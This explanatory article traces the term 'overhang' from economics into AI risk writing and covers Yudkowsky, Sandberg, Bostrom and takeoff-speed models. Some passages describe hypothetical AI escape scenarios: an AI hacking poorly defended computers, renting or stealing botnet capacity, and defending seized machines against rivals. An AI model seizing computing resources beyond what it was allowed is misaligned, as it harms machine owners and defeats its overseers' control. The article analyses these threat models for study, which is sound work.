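# "Overhang" in AI risk writing: where the term came from and how its meaning changed

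## What is an overhang, and which ideas about AI does the word depend on?

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an overhang is a built-up stock of something that people could quickly put to use once a missing piece arrives. Around 2010, writers had computing hardware in mind. They worried that the first AI to match a human mind might appear when the world already had enough machines to run a great many copies of it. By 2026, AI companies were using "capability overhang" to mean the useful abilities of existing AI products that most people and firms don't use.

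Other uses fall in between, and writers often don't explain which one they mean. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that people either avoid such terms or define them every time. Its author had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers.

### The word outside AI

In everyday English an overhang is a part that sticks out over something else, such as the edge of a roof. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary also lists a business meaning, an amount beyond what is needed, as in an overhang of unsold goods. In Merriam-Webster, one meaning of the verb is to remain poised to inflict harm or distress, and the example is a father whom the cost of college has been overhanging for years. Merriam-Webster's website also collects recent examples automatically, including a recipe's two-inch overhang of parchment paper and a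 line by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *Fortune* in April 2026 about the capability overhang "that so many AI labs talk about".

Economists apply the word to several kinds of accumulation. The one most like what AI writers describe is the money overhang of the Soviet-type planned economies. The state set shop prices there, kept many of them low, partly as a subsidy and partly for ideological reasons, and seldom adjusted them because it also wanted stable prices. Goods ran short, and households that couldn't find what they wanted to buy held on to their money. In the encyclopedia entry *Monetary Overhang*, Pekka Sutela defines the overhang as the money these consumers accumulate beyond what they would if goods were freely available. He reports estimates that these forced savings made up 9 percent of Russian monetary savings in 1965 and 42 percent in 1989. He adds that one can think of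 the overhang as repressed inflation, a rise in prices that would already have happened if the state had let it.

Many people feared that once the state stopped controlling prices, households would spend their stored-up money all at once and set off hyperinflation. Osband and Lin (1992) disagreed in *Can the Release of a Monetary Overhang Trigger Hyperinflation?*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. They found that whether a country's budget, monetary and labour-market policies are destabilising typically doesn't depend on how much money people have stored up, but they allowed that its release could cause a large initial shock to real wages, meaning what a wage can buy. Russia freed some of its prices in January 1992, and inflation that year reached 2,400 percent, which made prices about 25 times higher than before. Sutela blames the liberalisation, but the figure doesn't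 refute Osband and Lin, since government policy could have kept prices climbing well after households had spent their old savings.

Economists also disagree about whether there was much of an overhang. Nearly all accept that particular goods were scarce. But according to Sutela, it is still debatable whether goods as a whole fell short of what people wanted to buy, because prices could move freely in collective farmers' markets and the grey economy, which might have absorbed the spare money. A government that does have an overhang can also reduce it before lifting price controls by getting more goods into the shops, selling state property, or confiscating part of the money through a currency reform.

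A debt overhang, by contrast, does harm for as long as the debt remains, rather than through a sudden release. Krugman (1988), in *Financing vs. Forgiving a Debt Overhang*, defines it as an inherited debt so large that creditors don't confidently expect to get all of it back. Suppose a country owes 100 today, can pay 40 today and could pay another 55 next year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, next year's 55 is worth 50 now, so its payments are worth 90 today against a debt of 100. It needs to borrow 60 to get through this year, and no outside lender will provide that in return for at most 55 a year later. Krugman adds that the country has little reason to make painful reforms, because if they allow it to pay more, most of the gain goes to its creditors.

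So the AI uses resemble the money overhang much more than the debt overhang. Whether AI writers took the word from economics is unclear. When the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg wrote of a "hardware overhang" in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), he put the phrase in quotation marks and didn't explain where it came from. Anyone who knew the word "overhang" from its use for unsold goods or roofs could have arrived at the phrase independently.

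### The ideas about AI

*Compute* is the field's word for computing power, which people count in arithmetic operations or chips. A phone and a warehouse full of chips can run the same calculation, but the warehouse has far more compute and might finish in a second what would take the phone years.

An *algorithm* is the method a computer follows to get a result. To find one name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer could read from the top, which might take a million steps. It could also open the list in the middle, see which half the name must be in, and repeat with that half, which takes about twenty. The second method can cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 50,000 on the same machine. AI can therefore improve through better chips or better algorithms, and many arguments about overhangs depend on one getting ahead of the other. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other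 Technologies?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, compares this to vehicles, where engineers can improve the design or wait for a better engine.

*Training* is the one-time computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a program whose many internal numbers are more or less random, and has a computer adjust them until the program's outputs fit an enormous collection of text or other examples. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Training a translation model might take a company months, and inference then happens each time a customer uses the model to translate a document.

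Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog guessed that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 10,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) to train and could run on about 8. If that's right, the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 1,250 copies of it at once. This is one person's rough estimate, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Human skill can't be copied this way, because each new surgeon has to be trained separately.

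*Human-level AI* means a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. A program that could work as a firm's bookkeeper, move to its legal department and then learn Portuguese would qualify, but one that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. Many writers use *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, to mean much the same thing. Neither term has an exact threshold, so some disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive are probably about what would count.

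The *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would set off rapidly compounding gains. Suppose a company builds a program that is as good at AI research as its best engineer. The company can make a thousand copies, have them design a better program, and then copy that one. Sandberg rated the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion "moderately plausible" because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution didn't shape humans to be especially good at AI research. He also assumed that an AI's effective intelligence rises with the amount of fast hardware its owners can give it, so the number of machines available when the first such AI appears could matter a lot.

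*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. In thirty years, a parliament could pass a law, see how it worked and amend it several times, but a month might be too short to pass one at all. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the practical difference as one of warning. Just before a fast takeoff, conventional wisdom would still hold that world-changing AI was thirty years away, and researchers would need to have their safety methods ready in advance, with no chance to experiment. In a slow takeoff, they could make some mistakes and correct them, though the process would be muddled and no single actor would have much control.

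Writers don't agree on when takeoff begins, either. A reader commenting on *Taboo “compute overhang”* pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, treated takeoff as starting after people build AGI, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has it starting earlier. The difference matters for overhangs because someone who follows Bostrom will ask how much spare computing power an existing AGI could use, while someone who follows Christiano may care more about whether a developer could suddenly use much more compute to build one.

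The link between overhang and takeoff is old. *AI Takeoff*, an archived page from LessWrong's wiki, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, with the claim that large "resources overhangs" would make a hard (fast) takeoff more likely. Building new chip factories takes years, which limits how quickly an AI could grow more powerful by getting more hardware. If the hardware already exists, that limit goes away. An overhang can therefore matter much more to someone who believes in an intelligence explosion than to someone who doesn't, even when they agree on how many chips there are.

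### Three questions to ask of any overhang

Since the same word covers so many situations, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What has piled up?
2. What missing piece is holding it back?
3. What does the writer expect to happen once that piece arrives?

If a pension fund wants to sell its ten million shares in a company, and investors trade only two hundred thousand of the company's shares on an ordinary day, traders would call the fund's holding an overhang. MoneyWeek's *Stock overhang* applies the phrase to a block of shares, or of some commodity, big enough to flood the market if its owner sold it all at once.

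The block of shares, equal to fifty days of normal trading, is what has piled up, and the missing piece is the fund's order to sell. Traders expect the price to fall when the order comes because there won't be enough buyers at today's price. The effect can also begin before the release, which the bare questions could hide. If traders know the fund is trying to sell, the share price will tend to sag until the whole block is sold. The fund also has some control over the outcome, since it can sell a little each week and spread the fall over a year.

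People can disagree with any one of these answers and accept the others. One analyst might doubt that the fund still holds ten million shares. Another might accept the number but think the fund is bluffing about selling. A third might believe the fund will sell but expect the price to hardly move, because a rival investor has wanted a stake for years. The argument over Soviet savings divides in a similar way. The economists who point to the farmers' markets doubt that there was much of a stock, whereas Osband and Lin assume the stock existed and dispute what its release would do. The question about a missing piece has no good answer for Krugman's debt overhang, which suggests that the word means something different there.

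"Overhang" has had several meanings in AI writing, given here in roughly the order they appeared. A *hardware overhang* means that more computing hardware exists than the first human-level AI needs, so many or fast copies can run at once. An *algorithmic overhang* means that better methods could get far more out of existing computing power. LessWrong's wiki page *Computing Overhang*, which users were already editing in October 2012, uses its title as the name for this situation. *Compute overhang* later came to mean that developers could quickly make the largest training runs much larger with money and chips already available. An *inference overhang* exists when the compute used to train a model is enough to run a very large number of copies of it, and a *data overhang* exists when there is useful training material that models haven't yet learned from. *Capability overhang* first meant things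 a released model can do that nobody has yet discovered or drawn out of it, but AI companies now mostly use it for known abilities that people, firms and countries leave largely unused.

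## Who first wrote of a hardware overhang, and what was the argument?

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "hardware overhang" in "Hard Takeoff", a blog post of 2 December 2008, before Sandberg used it in his 2010 post. Yudkowsky didn't define it, and he described a "subtler sort" of hardware overhang as if his readers already knew the ordinary sort, so the phrase is probably older than his post. He and the people he argued with had been discussing such questions by email for at least a decade. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, debated the ideas of the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge on the Extropians mailing list, and Vinge and Yudkowsky both joined in. The phrase could easily have started in an email or in conversation.

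### The idea before the phrase

The idea that computers would be powerful enough to think before anyone knew how to program them to do so is much older than the term "hardware overhang". Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, find versions of the same argument in the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in Vinge (1993) and in the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999). ("Singularity" is an older word for roughly what an intelligence explosion would bring about.) The argument is that computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so within a few decades processing power greater than a human brain's will be cheap. Someone will then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

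These writers wanted to show that AI was coming fairly soon and had no particular interest in spare hardware, but their second step implies an overhang. If the software takes up to twenty years to catch up, the hardware will by then have had up to twenty years to improve past the level the software needs.

Vinge came close to the idea of a hardware overhang in the 1993 essay copied online as *vernor vinge on the singularity*. He thought it foolish to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as a brain, apart from the "far-fetched" possibility of an AI that was literally slow. He thought it much more likely that the software would be tricky to write and take many false starts. If getting the software right takes years of trial and error on computers as powerful as a brain, computers should be much more powerful than a brain by the end.

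Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) makes the case that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of this century. He estimated the brain's processing power and when computers would match it, then considered how programmers might produce the software, for example by copying the way brains learn. He calculated that if his estimate of the brain's power were ten times too low, the latest date for brain-level hardware would be only three to five years later, because computers were improving quickly.

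That is reassuring for predicting a date but not for measuring an overhang, because if an AI needs ten times more computing power than expected, a given set of machines can run only a tenth as many copies. The early estimates differed by a factor of a thousand or more. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists one by Moravec of 10<sup>11</sup> arithmetic operations a second to run a mind and one by Bostrom of 10<sup>14</sup>. He also reports that simulating a brain in detail might take between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>.

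### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

"Hard Takeoff" was one post in a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, mostly about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky's general claim was that an AI rewriting its own methods would either run out of improvements or become more capable explosively fast. For it to progress at a pace people could follow, each improvement would have to make the next one harder by almost exactly the right amount, which he thought unlikely.

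Yudkowsky then considered what he called a resource bonanza. Suppose an AI is running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It learns to find security holes in other people's computers and takes over the badly defended ones, or it earns money and rents more machines. Its methods are no better than before, but it has far more computing power. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. Even so, fifty years of work would take five. Each improvement would also run on ten thousand times as many machines, and so be more likely to lead to others. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can start a chain reaction.

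Yudkowsky didn't think computing power was enough without good methods. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc, a long-running project to build AI from hand-written facts and rules, even on a computer the size of the Moon. But he noted that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

The "subtler sort" of overhang comes from the difference in speed between processors and neurons. A processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, and a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the processor was about twenty million times faster at doing one thing after another. Someone who recognises a face in a second can use a chain of at most about a hundred neural steps, so the brain must do an enormous amount at once. Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel activity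 only makes up for slow neurons, for instance by looking up stored answers. If so, a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster of computers might think much faster than a person while using less computing power in total. He wrote that "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory" that solving the theory could produce a sudden jolt.

A reader replied that the brain computes in parallel and that a hundred or two hundred steps a second is enough for a creature with human senses. Today's AI chips also do many calculations in parallel, which seems to fit the reader's view better than Yudkowsky's. But his broader point about unused hardware doesn't depend on which view is right.

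He then described a "still subtler kind" of overhang in people's failure to make efficient use of the experimental data they already have. So even in the earliest post that can be dated, the word covered spare machines, fast processors that nobody knew how to use for thinking, and data, which isn't hardware.

Another reader complained that Yudkowsky refused to make numerical predictions yet called a gentle takeoff unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that these are different problems. An astronomer might be unable to say exactly where an asteroid will go, but could still say that it's unlikely to pass through a small gap on its way to hitting the Earth. That's a fair answer if the gap is small, but he didn't measure the gap, and much of his disagreement with Hanson was about its size.

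### The software-limited argument

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, was working by 2010 at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). On 6 October 2010 he and Sandberg gave a talk at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich, which Sandberg summarised the next day in *Why early singularities are softer*. Sandberg may well have got the phrase from Shulman, though the summary doesn't settle this. Their talk developed an argument that Yudkowsky's post had only hinted at.

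They began with the old claim that cheap brain-level hardware would soon lead to human-level AI, and asked how much hardware helps. In many areas of AI, they found only a weak link between hardware and progress. Faster computers had clearly improved chess programs, computer vision and text processing, and had let researchers use larger collections of data, but better software often produced bigger jumps. According to Sandberg, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without anything like an equal improvement in machine intelligence.

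So perhaps progress in AI depends on inventions that researchers can't hurry. Sandberg suggested that ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't beat a thousand people working for ten, though the total labour is the same. Some ideas depend on earlier ideas, and researchers have to run an experiment and see the results before they know what to try next.

What happens when human-level AI finally arrives depends on which of the two things, hardware or software, came last:

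- If hardware was the limit, the software was ready and waiting for a big enough computer. Researchers will build the first AI as soon as they can afford to, so it will use nearly all the computing power that a very rich project can buy. They'll have little left over for extra copies, and the number of copies can then grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper.
- If software was the limit, hardware went on improving for years after it was good enough. When somebody finds the missing idea, the same project can immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version. A sharp intelligence explosion is then possible.

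As an invented example, suppose that in 2030 a computer that can run one human-level AI costs $1 billion, the richest project has $1 billion to spend, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project can run one copy that year. On the same budget it could run two in 2032 and 32 in 2040, so people would have some time to see what was happening.

Now suppose that the software is twenty years late. By 2050 the price has halved ten times, so a computer that can run one copy costs a little under $1 million, and the same $1 billion buys enough for 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, copies on the first day. In general the number of copies is 2 to the power of the delay divided by the halving time. The result changes a lot with both numbers:

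| How late the software is | Copies if prices halve every 2 years | Copies if prices halve every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 32 | about 10 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | about 100 |
| 30 years | about 33,000 | 1,024 |

The table also assumes that people know how much computing power one copy needs. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so switching from one to the other could create or remove the entire twenty-year overhang in the example.

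Shulman and Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early singularity that at first grows only about as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg added that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity. This is a slightly odd result, since people who doubt that AI is coming soon often also doubt that it will be sudden.

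One coherent way to hold both views is to expect hardware to stop improving. If prices in the example stop falling in 2040, there is room for only 32 copies of software that arrives in 2050, instead of 1,024. Sandberg partly acknowledged this when he mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long trend of chips getting denser and cheaper, as a possible policy, though he then asked who would want to do that.

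His main worry was that a late breakthrough would be dangerous as well as abrupt. As with any fast takeoff, there would be little warning, and whoever got there first would have a large advantage and a reason to skimp on safety. He thought institutions set up in advance might help, for example by restraining arms races. But he also saw that people are least likely to fund them during a long period of disappointing AI research, even though by his argument that is when the overhang is growing.

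He suggested two other ways out. Researchers could try to remove the software limits now, which he thought was presumably very hard. Or they could speed up work on brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a scanned human brain, in the hope that hardware would be the limit. But if neuroscience were the slow part, hardware would accumulate in the same way.

### How the phrase spread

Over the next few years several people repeated the argument, many of them with ties to the Singularity Institute. Only some of them used the phrase.

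Salamon (2011), who was at the institute, wrote in a January abstract that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, there might be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than human speed by the time people had designed the software. She did not call this an overhang.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, did use the phrase, at a London-based futurist group's event in April 2011. Wood (2011), in *Future technology*, quotes him as saying that each year without the AI algorithm adds to "a massive hardware overhang". He said the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence needs, and could also take over computers on the internet. Like Sandberg, Tallinn imagined that one discovery was missing. To show how suddenly a discovery can come, he cited Andrew Wiles, who announced a proof of Fermat's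 Last Theorem in 1993 after mathematicians had tried for centuries to find one.

A reader of Wood's blog objected in 2014 that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already allowed for the extra hardware in his forecasts. The reader also suggested that unused computing power might slow progress, because manufacturers have less reason to sell faster desktop computers if people use only a tenth (the reader's figure) of what their current ones can do.

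Wood ended his post by comparing AI to an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that 60 percent of the lithium in the bomb was inert. Wood offered this as an example of people underestimating a new technology, but by 2018 another website was citing him for the claim that the test was an example of a hardware overhang. The test fits Sandberg's argument poorly. The bomb did contain a stock of material that turned out to be usable, but the designers weren't waiting for a missing piece that would let them use it.

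Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey of the ways digital minds might outdo human ones defines a "hardware advantage" as any computing power beyond the minimum needed to match a brain. Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made a similar point under the heading "Duplicability". Designing the first AI would take a lot of research, but making more would only mean copying a program, so the number of AIs could quickly grow to fill the available hardware. They didn't use the word "overhang" for this either. They explicitly did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware determines how fast software improves. Their argument is less ambitious than Shulman and Sandberg's because it doesn't predict how much hardware there will be, but it's also harder to refute.

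By 2013 Yudkowsky was more interested in how an AI would use its resources than in how many it would find. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks what an AI would gain by reinvesting its computing power, speed or better algorithms in further improvement. It quotes Sandberg's 2010 complaint that there was a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could happen. The phrase "hardware overhang" was by then common on LessWrong, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to many more readers in 2014.

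### Does software really wait for an insight?

The software-limited argument works only if the software is late for reasons that better hardware can't fix. If faster computers also help researchers find the missing ideas, the overhang will tend to limit itself. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) lists several links between hardware and software progress, including that more hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more varied ones, in the same time. Suppose the software in the example would have been twenty years late, but cheap computing saves ten of those years. The project then starts with 32 copies instead of 1,024.

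Hardware can also make up for bad software. Suppose an elegant program could run a human-level AI on one machine and a clumsy one needs a thousand. Researchers who haven't found the elegant program will build the clumsy one as soon as they can afford a thousand machines, and running it will take up most of their hardware. There will then be hardly any overhang when the first AI appears. The overhang in Sandberg's argument requires software that doesn't work on any amount of hardware until somebody has the right idea.

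However, an overhang could still develop later. Once the inefficient program worked, engineers would have every reason to make it need less computing power, and such improvements can be large. Sotala cites a report by the US president's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. If anything similar happened to a human-level AI, a project that could barely run one copy at first might later run thousands on the same machines. But the gains in Sotala's example took fifteen years, and by then people would know that the AI existed.

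Hanson's contributions to the 2008 debate suggest a more general doubt. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson didn't think a few more key insights would have made much difference. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

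If AI is like that, there may be no single missing piece. People would put some of the spare hardware to use after each small improvement, as they did with spreadsheets and search engines. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case was different because the gains from his tools didn't feed back strongly enough into making better tools, whereas an AI's would. That explains how an AI could pull away once it was good enough to improve itself, but not why the hardware would sit idle until then. On that narrower question, Hanson's objection seems stronger.

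### Do a thousand copies do a thousand times the work?

Sandberg's assumption that effective intelligence grows in proportion to hardware is hard to reconcile with his reason for thinking the software would be late. If ten thousand people can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, then a thousand AI researchers probably can't do in one day what one can do in a thousand days. They would have to wait for each other's results and for their experiments to finish.

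Sotala uses a rule from computer science called Amdahl's law to show how serious the waiting can be. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* processors and the rest has to happen in order, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

With a thousand processors, a job that is 90 percent divisible goes about ten times faster, and one that is 99 percent divisible goes about 91 times faster. The rule is about computer programs, so it's only a rough guide to research. Sotala also softens it by noting that people who get more processors often use them on a larger problem, and it's usually the divisible part that grows.

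Yudkowsky expected more from an AI that used the extra hardware to become one bigger mind than from one that made many copies of itself. He wrote that a thousand scientists who talk to each other aren't equivalent to one scientist who has read everything they have read, and that four chimpanzees don't add up to a human, although a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. A single mind would avoid the problem of coordinating many copies, but nobody knew in 2008 whether adding hardware was enough to make a mind grow. Faster hardware would also let an AI think faster, but it wouldn't speed up an experiment that takes a month.

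Forethought's more recent *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research by itself, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, so progress would become much faster. This conclusion is close to Shulman and Sandberg's, but the argument doesn't depend on a twenty-year wait for a missing idea.

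*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out what else would have to be true. Researchers need computers for their experiments as well as time to think. The paper's model can be written in a simplified form as

rate of improvement in *A* = *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *E* is research effort. The number φ is larger if past progress makes further progress easier, and λ is larger if extra effort speeds up progress more. Effort combines computing power for experiments with thinking, which the AIs do. If hardware is fixed, better algorithms let it run more AIs, so the amount of thinking grows with *A*.

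Improvement becomes explosive if the right-hand side grows faster than *A* itself, and whether it does depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments:

- If it can replace them easily, the condition is φ + λ > 1.
- In an intermediate case, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the share that computing power contributes to the effort.
- If it can't replace them well, the condition is just φ > 1. Extra thinkers eventually have nothing useful to do, because the fixed amount of computing power caps the effort.

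With made-up values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sums come to 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5, so there's an explosion if thinking easily replaces experiments and none otherwise. According to the paper, if φ alone were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion.

Still, hardware that has piled up for twenty years can also be used for experiments. The project with room for 1,024 copies could run 512 and use the other half of its machines to test their ideas. Even if the third case is right, the project would begin with a large jump in research capacity, but the jump wouldn't turn into an explosion unless something else, such as more hardware, kept it going. So an overhang might produce a sudden but limited gain, which is easy to miss when the choice is between "soft" and "sharp".

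### Whose hardware is it?

The size of an overhang depends heavily on which machines the AI or its owners can use. Shulman and Sandberg's version requires only computers the project can pay for itself. Tallinn and Yudkowsky also had in mind the rest of the world's computers, which an AI would have to rent or steal.

Sotala estimated how much computing power an AI might steal. Criminals already assemble networks of hacked computers called botnets, and he assumed one of 350,000 machines, the upper end of the published estimates. He based their speed on Folding@home, a scientific project in which about 290,000 volunteered computers reached around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, the botnet would reach about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> if personal computers became a hundred times faster. If one mind needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, the faster botnet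 could run about 12,000 copies.

He called this figure relatively conservative because it assumes that the AI is no better at hacking than the best human criminals. But it also assumes that the AI can split itself among hundreds of thousands of home computers with ordinary internet connections. That works well for a protein simulation but might not for a mind that has to keep passing information between its parts, so the figure is better read as an upper limit for that botnet.

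Stolen machines may not be much use for research, either. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* treats the AI as an investor deciding how to use its resources. An AI in a laboratory could spend all its time improving itself because somebody else pays for the equipment, but laboratories don't have much equipment. An AI running on stolen computers seems unlikely to spend more than 10 percent of its time on basic research. That figure isn't based on measurement, but if it's roughly right, Sotala's 12,000 copies would still do the research of about 1,200. Sandberg once listed seven things that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, including available hardware, investment, experiments and the complexity of software. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a reply to that list published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, claims to refute the argument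 that such bottlenecks rule out an explosion.

In 2008, Hanson argued that a single competitor is less likely to pull far ahead when information leaks easily and rivals share standards, because the others can copy the best design. If the missing software leaked in the first week, every company with spare computers could run its own copies. The world might still change very quickly, since just as many machines would be in use, but no single project would have all of them. Yudkowsky replied that many users can in principle share a design but not the same computers. An AI that took over all the poorly defended machines on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

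## What did Bostrom and AI Impacts make of the term?

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, treats a hardware overhang as one of several things that could make an AI improve very quickly soon after it reaches human level. The idea appears in his fourth chapter, on the speed, or "kinetics", of an intelligence explosion. He asks how long it would take to get from the first machine with roughly human general intelligence to one far more capable than all of humanity combined. He separates this from the question of when the first machine will arrive, so someone could expect human-level AI to take a century and still think that superintelligence would follow within a week.

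Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes, hours or days. He admits that no change this large has ever happened as quickly as a fast or moderate takeoff would, so the historical base rate for both is zero. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, partly because of unused hardware.

### Effort divided by difficulty

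Bostrom proposes a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort going into making the system more intelligent, with skilled effort counting for more. *Recalcitrance* is the inverse of how much the system improves in response to that effort. Suppose two equally skilled teams work equally hard on two programs for a month. If one program improves twice as much as the other, its recalcitrance is half as great.

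In October 2014 a weekly LessWrong reading group discussed the chapter in the thread *Superintelligence 6*. One participant asked why Bostrom divided effort by recalcitrance. Bostrom had said only that intelligence would grow faster with more effort and a more responsive system, and many other formulas fit that description. He calls the relation "merely qualitative" and notes that anyone who knew the effort and the rate of improvement could calculate the recalcitrance. The relation is therefore true by definition, as the group's organiser labelled it. It can't show that a takeoff will be fast without separate reasons to expect effort to rise or recalcitrance to fall.

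Recalcitrance often rises, because people make the easiest improvements first. It can also fall, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy and the middle is hard, but the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. Bostrom thinks an AI's recalcitrance might fall around the time the AI reaches human level, and he considers three ways to improve such an AI: better algorithms, more knowledge and more hardware.

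Bostrom finds the algorithms hardest to judge. If programmers had been missing one key insight, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. A participant in the reading group answered that this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and that one could say the same about any project. But Bostrom's points about knowledge and hardware don't depend on improving the algorithms.

### Why more machines would suddenly help

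Suppose a company's AI can't quite do an engineer's job. If the company rents a thousand times as many machines, it gets a thousand copies that can't do the job. A month later an improved version can do it, and the same rental now does the work of a thousand engineers. Raising the money and signing the contract take about as much effort as before, but that effort now achieves far more. In Bostrom's terms, the recalcitrance of hardware has become very low.

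That works only if the machines already exist. Bostrom therefore uses "hardware overhang" to mean the possibility that, when someone creates human-level software, there will already be enough computing power to run "vast numbers of copies at great speed".

In the short term he expects computing power to grow in line with spending, so doubling the budget would double the number of copies of the AI that a project can run. A project whose AI runs on one personal computer could scale it up by a factor of thousands for $1 million, but an AI that already fills a supercomputer would be much more expensive to scale up. Custom chips might add a further factor of 10 to 100.

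The spare machines would also get more expensive as digital minds took up more of the world's computers. Investors would bid up the price until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy earned, so the first copies would be much more profitable than later ones. If only one project had the software, it might pay less for machines, since no rival would be bidding for them.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), which Bostrom wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, gives a simpler version. They call it "computing overhang" and, like Shulman and Sandberg, assume that the software comes late. Once it exists, AIs could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. The article gives computing overhang and self-improvement as two possible reasons for a sudden shift from human to machine control. In the book, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided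 by recalcitrance, so the two effects multiply. If an overhang cut recalcitrance to a tenth and the AI's own work raised optimization power tenfold, intelligence would grow a hundred times as fast.

Bostrom is less sure of this than his summary might suggest. He says the first human-level AI might come from a big project that already uses very expensive supercomputers, at a time when chips have stopped getting cheaper. In that case there would be few machines to add, and he accepts that the takeoff might be slow.

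### Ready-made knowledge

Bostrom uses "content overhang" for a similar situation involving knowledge instead of machines. He uses "content" to mean the parts of an AI's software other than its core algorithms, such as stored facts and libraries of special skills.

Bostrom's example starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington system that extracted simple information from 500 million web pages. He imagines a distant descendant that reads about as fast as TextRunner and understands as much as a ten-year-old child. It thinks faster than an adult and has a better memory but knows much less, so overall it might be about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress and is well above human level, although nobody has changed its algorithms.

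In this kind of overhang, the resource is centuries of human writing, which becomes useful once an AI can understand it. Brain emulations might gain less from it, because they would have human memory limits unless someone changed their design. Bostrom adds that the overhang exists only if the AI reaches human level without having already absorbed the material.

Bostrom also mentions an "algorithm overhang", meaning algorithmic improvements that people have already designed, but thinks it less likely. In an endnote he says one might count neural networks as an example. Researchers invented them, found that they needed too much computing to work well, and returned to them when fast graphics chips made them practical to run. The methods existed before the hardware they needed, which is the opposite of a hardware overhang.

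### Wouldn't developers have used it already?

One participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read extremely fast wouldn't have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Similarly, if hardware was cheap and useful, and could partly make up for poor software, the project would probably have been using a lot of it already. The participant expected developers to use every source of improvement they could find before reaching human level.

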